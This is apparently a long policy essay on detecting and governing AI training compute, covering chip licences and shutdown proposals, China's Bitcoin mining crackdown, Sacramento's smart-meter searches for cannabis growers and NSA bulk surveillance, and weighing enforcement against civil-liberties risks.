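Fleet Intelligence can't stop a chip from working, and neither could the basic location checks in the Chip Security Act. But in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Foster described a plan for chips that would not start without a proper licence. The Act left that out, but he intends to introduce a separate bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate any advanced AI chip.

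A January 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, describes one way to limit how much processing an AI chip can do. An issuer signs a digital licence that allows a particular chip to do a fixed amount of processing. The chip checks the signature, counts the processing it does, and stops or slows down when the allowance runs out. The chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection, because its owner can load a new licence by hand.

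Such licences could help to find illegal training on privately owned chips. An H100 at half speed performs about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 780 monthly licences of that size. An issuer who added up each owner's licences would notice anyone with enough capacity for such a run, though a busy chatbot service would need just as many. The issuer would also have to know who was really behind each request, the same problem cloud companies have with customers who split their work across accounts.

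An issuer can shut down a chip by refusing to renew its licence. Plan A's remote halt would need to work faster, perhaps through a signed stop command or licences that last only a few days. Shorter licences would give an owner who has done nothing wrong less time to contest a shutdown. A company that the government had unfairly cut off might have weeks to go to court under a 90-day licence, but under a daily licence its machines would stop before a judge had read the case.

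RAND also proposed "fixed sets", which limit which other chips a chip can communicate with. Small groups of chips could work together normally, but their owners could not join them into a large cluster. This would seriously hinder ordinary training, but it would do less against the methods behind Covenant-72B, whose participants needed only eight chips in one place and exchanged updates over the internet. Some channel has to stay open, because a chip that could send nothing to the outside world would be useless.

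The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that attackers might learn to exploit such controls, disabling chips in hospitals or power stations. It compares the controls to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while letting the government listen. The next year, AT&T researcher Matt Blaze found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out, and the project failed. The center wrongly describes the flaw as a way for outsiders to get in through the government's backdoor. The comparison therefore supports a different objection, that a badly designed control may burden honest users without restricting the people it was meant for.

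Under the 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, nothing in the Act "shall be construed as directing" the Commerce Department to require a kill switch. This wording means only that the Act does not order one, and a later government could look for authority elsewhere. CAIS Action Fund therefore overstates the protection when it replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

### Proofs about a training run

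A government enforcing a limit on training would ideally learn only the size of each run. Yonadav Shavit set out the basic method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his design, software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model parameters held in the chip's memory. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the parameters, and nobody can recover them from it.

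The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the model. Inspectors later read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to show which declared run produced each one. To check that the record is genuine, the inspectors have parts of the training repeated on trusted equipment and compare the results. The developer's secrets can stay inside that equipment.

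The sample can be fairly small if the forbidden run is large. If a share f of the chips worked on it and inspectors check n chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of those chips is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips took part in a training run, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one chip in 10,000 took part, they would need to check about 30,000 for the same chance. Inspectors would also miss any chips they didn't know about, so Shavit also proposes monitoring the supply chain. His system deliberately excludes consumer devices.

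*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more developed design, with six largely independent layers of checks, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, which a suspicious government could trust more readily than a rival's hardware. The other three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The scheme is designed for operations with thousands of advanced chips, so it would be of little use against a training run on 16 chips.

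Some of the parts exist. Recent Nvidia chips, for example, can prove to a distant computer that they are genuine and correctly configured. But Baker and colleagues say many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined attackers, and no country uses a complete system.

### Who holds the keys

The danger of each mechanism depends more on who can change it than on what it does in normal use. The table assumes governments adopt each one widely.

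| Mechanism | State in December 2026 | What it reveals | Who holds the keys | What one government could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Prototypes; Nvidia sells software that shows location | Roughly where an owner's chips are | The chip maker and whoever runs the servers | Find an opponent's chips and seize them |
| Expiring licence | Proposal | Which chips are in use, and roughly how much | The licence issuer | Refuse to renew an opponent's licences |
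| Remote shutdown | Proposal; Nvidia denies that its chips have it | Very little | Whoever can sign a stop command | Switch off a company, or another country's chips, at once |
| Limit on links between chips | Proposal | Nothing | Nobody, if the factory makes it permanent | Set a lower limit for future chips |
| Proof about a training run | Some parts exist | The size of a run, or whatever else the rules require | The chip maker and the inspectors | Add rules about what a model may learn |

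A permanent limit on links is the least useful to a future tyrant because nobody could turn it against a particular person after the sale. Location checks are also fairly harmless while they cover only data-centre chips, which mostly belong to companies. They would intrude much more on individuals if governments extended them to single gaming cards. Even a check accurate only to 50 miles could lead the police to a house through the internet address it used.

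Proofs about training protect commercial secrets very well, but a censor could also use them. If a developer has to account for all of its training data, inspectors can test that data against any rule they like. A system that confirms a run stayed below 10^24 FLOP could also confirm that the model was not trained on any banned book. The privacy protection would still work as designed, because inspectors would learn only whether the developer had obeyed the rule.

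Splitting the keys between rival governments helps, but the effect depends on how many signatures a chip needs to keep running. If it needed signatures from both the United States and China, neither government could seize the other's chips and use them, but either could shut down any chip in the world by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, an owner would lose access only when both governments refused. That would protect a dissident better but would ruin the treaty, because each government could keep its own hidden project running. A treaty needs both governments to be able to shut down each other's chips.

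The American measures have no such balance, because one company would hold most of the data and one government could demand it. Nvidia's chips already run only firmware (built-in control software) that Nvidia has signed, so officials could in theory order the company to write an update that disables chips, though owners might refuse to install it. Nvidia has published the monitoring software's code, which lets customers see what the current version does, but the next version could behave differently.

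The Chip Security Act would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every advanced chip that leaves the United States. Rehman wants to make that record compulsory, partly because it could help enforce a future AI treaty. Export officers would then be compiling the list for export control, while its supporters already hope to use it for treaty enforcement.

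## China's Bitcoin mining ban and Sacramento's electricity searches

An AI chip that doesn't report its location still needs electricity, which is usually metered. Two governments have tried to find hidden equipment by its electricity use. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021 and searched for machines nationwide. In Sacramento, California, police spent about a decade searching the electricity records of ordinary homes for signs of illegal cannabis farms. Neither search concerned AI, but both targeted small, scattered sites that used a lot of power and whose owners wanted to avoid detection.

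### How China searched for miners

Bitcoin miners earn coins by adding batches of transactions to a shared ledger. A mining machine puts the latest batch and a trial number through a fixed formula and checks whether the result is below a target. If it isn't, the machine tries another number. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so a miner's income depends on how many guesses its machines make per second. This rate is usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a billion billion guesses. Most miners join a pool, which hands out work and shares the winnings in proportion to each member's guesses.

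China's central government called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining in May 2021, and in June the main mining provinces ordered mines to close. Electricity use was the most obvious clue, because a warehouse full of mining machines can use as much power as a small town. The state owns the large grid companies, so officials could ask them which customers had unusual consumption and have the supply cut off. Inner Mongolia opened a hotline for the public to report suspected mines. In the eastern provinces of Jiangsu and Zhejiang, officials looked for internet addresses in contact with mining pools and traced some to state institutions.

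Electricity records work well for finding big mining farms, and neighbours may notice the noise of cooling fans at smaller ones. By searching internet connections, officials can in principle find a single machine under an office desk, but they have to examine a great many other people's connections too, and a miner who connects through an intermediary will appear to be somewhere else.

### How much mining survived

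The best public estimates of where Bitcoin is mined come from Cambridge researchers, who use data from several large mining pools on where their members appear to be. According to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*, China had about half of the world's mining before the ban. Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021) reported that by the end of August 2021 the United States had the largest share, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia. China's share had apparently fallen to zero, but the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) then showed it rebounding to 22% in a single month.

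| Date | China's reported share of world mining | Approximate capacity in China |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021, before the ban | About half | 75 EH/s |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 |
| September 2021 | 22.29% | 30 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 21.11% | 40 EH/s |
| End of October 2025 | About 14% | 150 EH/s |

The last row uses a different source, an estimate by the mining data site Hashrate Index that Reuters reported in November 2025. It put China's share third in the world again. Reuters attributed the miners' return to cheap electricity and spare data-centre capacity, especially in provinces such as Xinjiang. China's share was smaller than in January 2022, but it represented nearly four times as much capacity because the whole network had grown to roughly 1,100 EH/s.

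The reported figure of zero is almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it unlikely that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites within a month. It thinks many never stopped, and used foreign intermediaries to hide their location until they felt safer. The centre's other figures support this. China's reported capacity rose by 30 EH/s in September, but the world total rose by only about 16 EH/s, so reported capacity outside China fell by about 14 EH/s while the industry was recovering. Germany and Ireland also had a combined reported share of about 5%, although the centre knows of no significant mining in either country.

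By January 2022, the ban had removed only about half of China's mining capacity. The remaining 40 EH/s would have needed about 1.2 gigawatts even if every machine had matched the most efficient then in use, at around 30 joules per trillion guesses. That is more than the computing hardware at the New Carlisle AI data centre can draw. The Chinese state controlled the grid and faced few legal limits on searches, yet that much equipment was still running at scattered, mostly small sites, some with their own electricity supply.

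These figures don't show how many of the machines officials failed to find and how many local officials chose to ignore. A province with surplus electricity has a reason to be lenient, and leniency would matter as much as failed detection to another government relying on the ban.

China found the big farms quickly. World mining capacity fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, its lowest point in the crackdown. But many owners shipped their machines abroad, and by late December capacity had almost returned to its level before the ban. The American share rose from 22% in June to 35% in August. Kazakhstan's share reached 18% before power cuts led its government to raise taxes on mining and pursue unregistered miners. A country that banned large AI training runs on its own could expect some of them to move abroad too, though export controls make AI chips harder to relocate than mining machines.

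### Why training is different from mining

A mining machine needs to communicate very little. It receives a short description of the next batch, occasionally returns a result, and never has to wait for another machine. Each participant in the Covenant run had to download about 2.5 terabytes a day, so network traffic could help investigators find a distributed training run in a way that it couldn't help them find miners.

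Payment may be the more important difference. A pool pays each member for their work, usually within a day or so. A miner with one machine therefore earns a small income whatever happens to everyone else. If the police seized 80% of a network's machines, the owners of the rest would earn more, because Bitcoin regularly adjusts the puzzle's difficulty to keep the pace of new batches steady. A secret training run with the same losses would take five times as long, assuming the remaining machines could still hold the model. There would be no finished product to sell until the run ended, and its organiser would have to pay the other owners or persuade them to wait.

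A large, scattered training run would therefore probably survive less well than Bitcoin mining did in China. The comparison fits the smallest runs better, because one owner has all the necessary chips and doesn't need anyone else's cooperation.

A search for forbidden AI training would also have to be more thorough than a search for Bitcoin mining. Cutting mining by half saves a lot of electricity, and the remaining half does no special harm. But if a single forbidden model could cause a catastrophe, leaving half the training sites running would be a failure. AI cases would also be harder to prove. A specialised mining machine can only mine, so finding one in operation is proof of mining, whereas a rack of AI chips has many lawful uses.

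### Sacramento's lists of high users

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) is a publicly owned electricity company with about 650,000 customers. Between 2009 and 2011 it installed smart meters to manage demand and reduce waste. The meters record consumption every hour and send the readings to SMUD every four hours. SMUD also has a unit that studies consumption patterns for signs of electricity theft, and this unit came to handle requests from the police.

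The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) describes how the searches worked. In about 2014, a police captain who was worried about violence and dangerous wiring at illegal cannabis farms arranged for the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) to supply lists of heavy electricity users. In the latest version of the process, a civilian employee of the police asked SMUD about every three months for all residential customers in particular zip codes who had used at least 2,800 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in the previous month. SMUD sent names, addresses and usage totals. The employee removed homes outside the city and returned the list. SMUD then checked the remaining homes for a steady load lasting 12 or 18 hours a day, because growers keep young plants under lamps for 18 hours and mature ones for 12.

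The homes that matched this pattern went onto a final list. Homes using less than 8,000 kWh a month generally received a warning letter, which gave the customer 30 days to correct any violation and asked them to contact a sergeant. If the customer did not reply, the police usually requested newer data and investigated further if the pattern continued. If a home used more than 8,000 kWh, or the police had dealt with its occupant or owner before, officers generally skipped the letter and started investigating, for instance by looking at the house from outside. They needed a warrant to search the house.

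The city argues that this was not dragnet surveillance because officers saw only monthly totals, not hourly readings. But SMUD's staff examined the hourly readings for them, and a household came under suspicion as a result. The police benefited from the sensitive data even though it stayed out of their files. Bostrom's structured transparency, which also limits what each official sees, could have the same weakness.

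The cut-off fell as the programme continued, from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group whose lawyers sued SMUD. On a form from October 2015, listed in EFF's *Stipulation re Voluminous Evidence* (2025), police asked for homes using more than 5,000 kWh. Two days earlier, the county sheriff's office had instead asked, on its own form, for "power wattage use over 5,000 watts", which is a rate of use, not a monthly total. A home drawing 5,000 watts constantly would use about 3,650 kWh in a month, less than the 5,000 kWh on the police form.

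The city says it lowered the cut-off because growers were buying more efficient equipment to avoid detection. A limit on AI clusters would have to fall for the same reason, but much faster. Sacramento's cut-off fell by 60% in nine years, while the limit on AI clusters would have to fall by 67% in the first year if algorithms improved threefold each year.

### The people on the lists

SMUD passed on more than 33,000 tips in a decade, according to EFF. The city's best evidence that the tips were useful is an expert's finding that nearly 97% of its investigations of illegal cannabis farms began with SMUD data. That figure shows how much the police relied on the tips, but not how often the tips were right, because it could have been the same even if every suspect had been innocent.

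In July 2023, SMUD sent the police data on more than 10,000 customers, according to *Electronic Frontier Foundation*, a Smart Meter Science newsletter article based on the plaintiffs' brief. After the police shortened the list, an analyst checked the remaining 4,800 locations and found a possible cannabis-growing pattern at four of them. A customer's total electricity use for the month was almost worthless on its own as evidence of cannabis growing. The analyst who mentioned using 3,500 kWh in a month would also have qualified for the first list.

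SMUD itself acknowledges in its *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025) that smart meters cannot identify particular devices, and that conclusions about the cause of high consumption are "all deductive guesses" without further information. Air conditioning, heat pumps, electric cars and large houses all increase consumption.

Some wrong guesses had serious consequences. Alfonso Nguyen, a college counsellor who uses a wheelchair, lives near Sacramento with his elderly mother and consumes more electricity than average because of a spinal injury. In his account on EFF's case page, *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, two sheriff's deputies told him that SMUD had reported his high usage and accused him of growing marijuana. When he asked for a warrant, one called him a liar, put a hand over his gun and threatened to arrest him. On an earlier visit, deputies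 had pushed his wheelchair aside and searched the house without a warrant. Nguyen (2025) testified in *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen in Support of Petition for Writ of Mandate* that they found nothing.

*A power utility is reporting suspected pot growers*, an Ars Technica report, describes how deputies made another suspect walk backwards out of his home in his underwear at about seven in the morning while his neighbours watched. It also covers a home where investigators suspected grow lights, but EFF says the equipment was mining cryptocurrency. A search for AI chips based on electricity use would presumably also turn up cryptocurrency miners and grow lights.

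The plaintiffs also said that SMUD and the police had targeted Asian residents. EFF reports that the city imposed nearly $100 million in cannabis fines within two years, more than 85% of it on owners of Asian descent. One SMUD analyst described a house as suspicious because it was "4k, Asian", and the police sent warning letters only in English and Chinese. EFF also says a police official removed the non-Asian names from one list before passing it on.

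SMUD denies any scheme to discriminate. It says that one of the messages replied to a tip that had already described the suspects as Asian, that another may not be authentic, and that nothing shows its staff helped select names. The fines alone don't prove bias, since nobody has established who was growing cannabis. But when a list includes thousands of innocent people, officials have to choose whom to pursue, and their prejudices can affect that choice even if the electricity data is neutral.

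### What the court stopped

EFF and a private law firm filed the lawsuit in September 2022 on behalf of a local Asian American group and one resident, the lawyer Khurshid Khoja. Nguyen joined it later. California law generally forbids publicly owned utilities from disclosing customers' electricity data, with exceptions including one for an "ongoing investigation". SMUD had printed those words on the form the police used, so the police automatically claimed the exception with each request.

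In November 2025 Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled that SMUD had broken the law. She found that a general interest in enforcing the cannabis rules did not count as an ongoing investigation. At the hearing she had called the programme "a dragnet for all the users within a particular zip code". According to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), she did not accept SMUD's arguments that it owned the data, that customers had consented, or that the First Amendment gave it a right to search the records and share them with the police.

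The ruling was narrower than EFF's announcement of the end of a "dragnet" might suggest. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) orders SMUD to stop supplying lists by zip code under that exception when there is no ongoing investigation. Police can still ask about a particular suspect. The court rejected every claim against the city and its police chief, as well as the claim that SMUD had violated the search-and-seizure clause of California's constitution. It also found that the Asian American group had no standing to sue.

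The victory therefore depends on a statute that legislators could amend. SMUD still has the meters, the hourly data and staff who know how to search it. If legislators created an exception for illegal AI training, SMUD could resume making the lists without new equipment.

The programme had been running for about eight years when the plaintiffs sued, and for eleven when they won. Their lawyers reviewed nearly 100,000 pages of documents and had to subpoena other local governments, because SMUD had kept little of its correspondence with the police. In March 2026 the lawyers asked for about $2.1 million in fees and costs. Few households could bring such a case, and most of those on the lists had no way of knowing it.

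SMUD argued that anyone worried about privacy could have paid $145, plus $14 a month, for an analogue meter. About 700 customers had one, compared with about 750,000 smart meters in use. An opt-out that so few people use offers little general protection, and police looking for hidden equipment might regard those 700 customers as suspicious.

### Kyllo and Naperville

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and two federal cases about heat and electricity help to establish what counts as one.

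Federal agents who suspected an Oregon man of growing marijuana pointed a thermal camera at his house from the street. They saw that part of the roof and one wall were unusually hot, which was consistent with powerful lamps. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was a search. The government normally needs a warrant if it uses a device that the public does not generally use to learn details of a home that it could otherwise have discovered only by going inside.

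A thermal camera would be an obvious way to look for AI chips, which turn nearly all their electricity into heat. *Kyllo* would prevent American police from driving through residential streets and scanning every house for them. But the decision protects homes much more clearly than commercial buildings, and this protection could weaken if thermal cameras became common. The agents in Oregon had also used the suspect's electricity bills to get their warrant, and the Court did not say that obtaining the bills was a search.

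*Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) concerned a city-owned electricity utility in Illinois that had installed meters recording consumption every 15 minutes. The federal appeals court for the region held that collecting these readings was a search, because they could reveal when people were at home and what they were doing. But it found the search reasonable, since the city wanted the data to run the grid, not to prosecute anybody. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city collected readings more often or made them easily available to the police.

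Sacramento's programme seems close to what they warned about, except that its readings were hourly. However, the Illinois decision did not bind the California court. SMUD and the city relied instead on a 1999 California ruling that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the total amount of electricity they use.

The two federal cases mainly restrict what the police can do with detailed data after a utility has gathered it. This offers some protection against misuse, but neither case stops a utility from gathering the data for its own purposes or anyone from building a surveillance system. Both cases apply only in the United States.

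### What AI chips look like on a meter

A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 16 chips with cooling need about 22 kilowatts. Running them for a month (730 hours) uses about 16,000 kWh. An average American home uses about 900 kWh a month, and a gaming computer that constantly draws half a kilowatt adds about 360 kWh. The table compares several loads with Sacramento's last cut-off.

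| Equipment running constantly | Monthly use | Total with an average home | Above 2,800 kWh? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 900 kWh | No |
| One gaming computer | 360 kWh | 1,260 kWh | No |
| One H100 | 1,000 kWh | 1,900 kWh | No |
| Two H100s | 2,000 kWh | 2,900 kWh | Barely |
| Six gaming computers | 2,160 kWh | 3,060 kWh | Yes |
| 16 H100s | 16,000 kWh | 16,900 kWh | Yes |

A home running 16 H100s, the limit MIRI proposes, would use nearly 19 times as much electricity as the average home. It would stand out, because very few innocent households would come close. Ordinary household wiring might not be able to supply that much power. High consumption is much weaker evidence in a commercial building, since a large supermarket can use ten times as much. Sacramento's lists covered only residential customers, but a search for AI chips would have to include businesses.

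Household electricity use would also quickly become a weaker sign of dangerous training if that training needed fewer chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 1.8 H100s could do in two years what 16 do now. Running them would bring an average home's electricity use to about 2,700 kWh, slightly below Sacramento's cut-off. In four years one gaming computer would be enough, and it would add roughly as much to the electricity bill as charging an electric car.

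Patterns of electricity use might help identify training runs for a while. A training run draws nearly constant power day and night, and a steady load of two kilowatts through the small hours is unusual in a home. Checking for this pattern might therefore remove most homes with air conditioners and electric cars from a list of heavy electricity users. It would still leave cryptocurrency miners, people with home servers, some medical equipment and anyone using AI chips for something legal. Nobody appears to have tested how well such a filter would work, and Sacramento's experience is only partly encouraging, because cannabis growing follows a 12- or 18-hour lighting cycle that computers don't share.

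### The false-alarm problem

Even an accurate test performs badly when almost nobody is guilty. Suppose a country with 130 million households contains 300 secret training sites in homes, and suppose a test detects every one of them but also wrongly flags 1% of innocent households. It produces 1.3 million false alarms, so the share of suspects who are guilty is

300 ÷ (300 + 1,300,000) ≈ 0.023%

or about one in 4,300. For half the suspects to be guilty, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent household in 430,000.

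A false-alarm rate of 1% isn't pessimistic for a low cut-off. Sacramento's list for July 2023, a month of heavy air conditioning, had 10,000 customers on it, about 1.5% of all SMUD customers. The same proportion of 130 million households would be about two million. Over a decade, SMUD's tips averaged 3,300 a year, or about one for every 200 customers. At that rate, a national programme would produce about 650,000 tips a year, though some of SMUD's tips may have been repeats about the same homes.

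Cannabis was also an easier target because illegal farms were common in Sacramento. The city collected a great deal in fines from them, and officers who worked through a list could expect to find some. With only 300 sites in a whole country, an officer could visit suspects for an entire career without finding one. People who almost never find anything tend to stop looking carefully or to lower their standard for what counts as suspicious.

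A determined government could still carry out the search. If each of the 1.3 million suspects took four hours to check, the search would occupy about 2,600 full-time officers for a year. Repeating it every three months, as Sacramento did, would take about 10,400, which is a small force for a large country. The burden would fall mainly on the people searched, since more than a million households would have to explain their medical equipment, home business or hobby, or let officials inspect their computers.

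More tests could reduce the number of innocent households flagged. If a second test also had a 1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, 13,000 innocent households would fail both, and a third such test would leave 130. In practice the mistakes would overlap. Someone who runs a small video-rendering business at home might fail all three tests, because they use a lot of electricity, buy powerful graphics cards and send large amounts of data over the internet.

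To narrow a list of heavy electricity users, officials would also want records of who had bought suitable hardware and how much data each connection carried, and they would have to match these records to names and addresses. The combined file on every household would improve detection and reduce police visits to innocent people, but it would also be far more useful to an authoritarian government than electricity records alone. Police could avoid most of this data collection by starting with a chip sale or a credible informant and then requesting the electricity records of one address, which the Sacramento judgment still allows.

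## Phone records and health codes put to new uses

SMUD installed smart meters to manage demand, and the police later used them to look for cannabis. Critics who warn of turnkey totalitarianism fear something much worse, the end of democracy. Two sets of safety systems are a test of that fear. The United States expanded its surveillance of phone calls and messages after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, and governments in Asia and Europe tracked infections by phone during the Covid-19 pandemic.

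### From Church to Snowden

A turnkey was originally a jailer. Builders later used the word for a project that the customer receives ready to operate, and the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" relies mainly on that meaning.

Senator Frank Church warned in 1975 of the risk now called turnkey totalitarianism. He was leading a Senate investigation into abuses by American intelligence agencies, and he said on television that the government could turn its technology for intercepting foreign messages against Americans at any time. There would then be "no place to hide", and a dictator could make resistance impossible. Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up a secret court to approve national-security wiretaps.

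The word "turnkey" comes from William Binney, a former National Security Agency (NSA) mathematician. Democracy Now!'s *Inside the NSA’s Domestic Surveillance Apparatus* (2013) says that he did much to automate the agency's worldwide eavesdropping and resigned in 2001 in protest at its growing surveillance at home. In an interview for Bamford's (2012) Wired article, *The NSA Is Building the Country’s Biggest Spy Center*, Binney held his thumb and forefinger close together and said that the country was "that far from a turnkey totalitarian state", a line that EFF soon repeated. He did not object to all interception. According to The Blaze (2012), he had proposed an automated system for obtaining warrants, which the government did not adopt.

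Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked classified documents about the agency's programmes in June 2013. In an interview that Popik, in *Turnkey Tyranny*, transcribes, he said that policy was the only thing restraining the surveillance state. One day a new leader would cite some crisis and "flip the switch", and the result would be "turnkey tyranny". (Bostrom borrowed the idea six years later for his own proposal.)

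Snowden's version is the easiest to test, because he described how the change would happen. It is easily confused with two lesser harms, either of which can do serious damage in a country that remains a democracy. A government may quietly widen the use of a system, often with its lawyers' approval, or individual officials may abuse the system by breaking rules that everyone else follows.

### The phone records of nearly everyone

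Snowden's first disclosure was that the NSA collected the records of most Americans' phone calls. Each record gave the two numbers, the time and the length of the call, but not what anyone said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) traces the programme to late 2001, when President Bush authorised it without court approval. From May 2006 the FISA court approved it about every 90 days, under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The board is an independent, bipartisan federal agency and had access to classified files.

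Before an analyst could search the records for a phone number, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that the number was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve the number's contacts, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of that second group. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, the third step alone would reach a million numbers (100 × 100 × 100). The NSA kept the records for five years.

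The board concluded that the programme had no adequate legal basis. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and the board thought that calling the whole nation's phone records "relevant" would make the word meaningless. Phone companies had to supply new records every day, although the law covered only records they already held. And the law gave this power to the FBI, not the NSA. The board also found that the programme violated a separate statute on the privacy of communications.

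The board could not identify a single case in seven years in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. Most of the useful leads duplicated information the FBI was already collecting.

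Supporters argued that such a database could have shown before September 2001 that one of the future hijackers was in the country. A system meant for rare disasters may go years without proving its worth, so seven years without such proof do not show that the programme was useless, but they do shift the burden of proof to its supporters. The board said a programme this intrusive needed "a strong showing of efficacy", and a government that wanted to search everyone's electricity or internet records for illegal training runs would face the same demand for evidence.

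The board found no bad faith and no significant deliberate misuse. The NSA had broken the court's rules several times, which the board blamed on the system's size and complexity. Still, the board warned of "mission creep". It thought the danger that officials would use the records to harass or blackmail people was more than theoretical, given how the government had misused personal information in the twentieth century. It also expected people to speak less freely to journalists, lawyers and campaign groups if they knew the government kept a list of their calls.

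The documented harm was therefore that government lawyers stretched a law about particular investigations to cover the entire population. The public could not have guessed this from reading the law. The FISA court heard only the government's side, and it first explained its approval in an opinion in August 2013, seven years after it began approving the programme and nearly three months after the leak.

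Outside scrutiny had failed too. The oversight board had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman took office the week before Snowden's disclosures. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving too few for a quorum. If a scheme for monitoring AI chips relied on a similar independent board, that board could also lose the members it needs to act, even if the law didn't change.

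### How the programme ended

The board voted three to two to wind the programme down, the technology site CIO reported. Both dissenters wanted an adequate replacement first. President Obama had already decided to require a judge's approval for each starting number and limit searches to two steps instead of three. Congress banned bulk collection in the USA Freedom Act of June 2015.

The replacement left the records with the phone companies, but the NSA could ask for the contacts of an approved number and the contacts of those contacts. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Program* (2020), 14 court orders in 2018 still produced more than 434 million records, some of them duplicates. The records involved 19 million phone numbers, an average of about 1.4 million for each order. A rule that requires suspicion about one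 person can expose many others if investigators may follow every connection. The same would apply to an inspector who traced everyone who had traded chips or data with a suspected AI developer.

Over four years the NSA used these records in 15 intelligence reports. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one of those led to a new investigation. The board again found no abuse, but the data contained repeated errors. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 and deleted the records, except those it had used in reports or needed for administration.

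This is good evidence that such surveillance systems can be dismantled, since a democratic government gave up a national database and later abandoned the smaller system that replaced it. But the public debate began only because a contractor broke the law, about twelve years after collection started. The agency was also giving up something of little use, and officials would presumably fight harder to keep a system that worked.

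### Searches of Section 702 data

The other large programme in Snowden's documents, run under Section 702 of FISA, has lasted much longer. Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, allows the government to intercept the calls, texts and emails of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) puts the number of targets at nearly 350,000 a year. When a target corresponds with an American, the American's messages to the target enter the database too, and the FBI can search it for an American's name or email address without asking a judge.

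*The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Locke Step, cites an April 2022 FISA court opinion that counted more than 278,000 of these searches as improper. They covered people arrested during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The court said FBI staff had searched for 133 people in connection with the Floyd protests to see whether the database linked any of them to terrorism.

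The targets were too mixed to look like one party's campaign against its enemies. The FBI blamed staff who had misunderstood the standard for a search, and the total does not show how many knowingly broke it. But staff still ran foreign-intelligence searches on people who had joined a protest or given money to a candidate, and an official with worse motives could have used the same system.

The FBI then tightened its procedures, for instance by changing its search software so that staff had to opt in to include Section 702 data. According to official figures, its searches for Americans fell from about three million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. The fall suggests that most of the earlier searches were unnecessary. If so, the software change protected more people than the written rules had.

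Individuals at the NSA have also deliberately abused its surveillance powers. In 2013 the agency's inspector general told Congress of 12 substantiated cases since 2003, several involving employees who had spied on partners or former partners. These cases involved the agency's wider eavesdropping, not the phone records programme.

Section 702 also serves more purposes than counterterrorism. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) quotes an objection from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, that agencies now use a temporary counterterrorism power against drugs and hackers and for domestic surveillance. Officials openly acknowledge the first two uses and, according to Grayer (2026) in *FISA*, defend the programme partly because it helps them stop fentanyl smuggling and ransomware. The statute has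 always covered foreign intelligence in general, so this widening was lawful. It was also popular, which makes it harder to reverse.

### The argument about warrants

For almost two decades, some members of both parties have wanted the FBI to get court approval before searching for an American's messages. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress that the government should not need another warrant to look at information it had already lawfully collected. A federal judge in Brooklyn ruled that warrantless searches for one US resident's messages had violated the Fourth Amendment, but she let prosecutors keep the evidence.

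Requiring a warrant does not guarantee an honest application. The FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign, went before a judge and still contained 17 significant errors and omissions. Locke Step responds that an inspector could find those errors only because agents had written and sworn the applications, whereas a database search leaves just a log entry. This seems right, and it applies equally to a chip registry. If officials must give a written reason for each search, misuse is easier to catch later, even if the judge approves nearly every request.

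### A law that lapsed and surveillance that continued

In 2026 some former supporters of the programme began to reason much as Snowden had. Grayer reports that Democrats who had backed it worried about renewing it under a Trump administration they did not trust. House Democrats would not support any extension while Bill Pulte, whose job had been regulating housing, remained acting director of national intelligence. The bill also lost the votes of 19 Republicans because it did not require warrants. The House defeated even a three-week extension by 218 votes to 198, and in June Section 702 expired for the first time since 2008.

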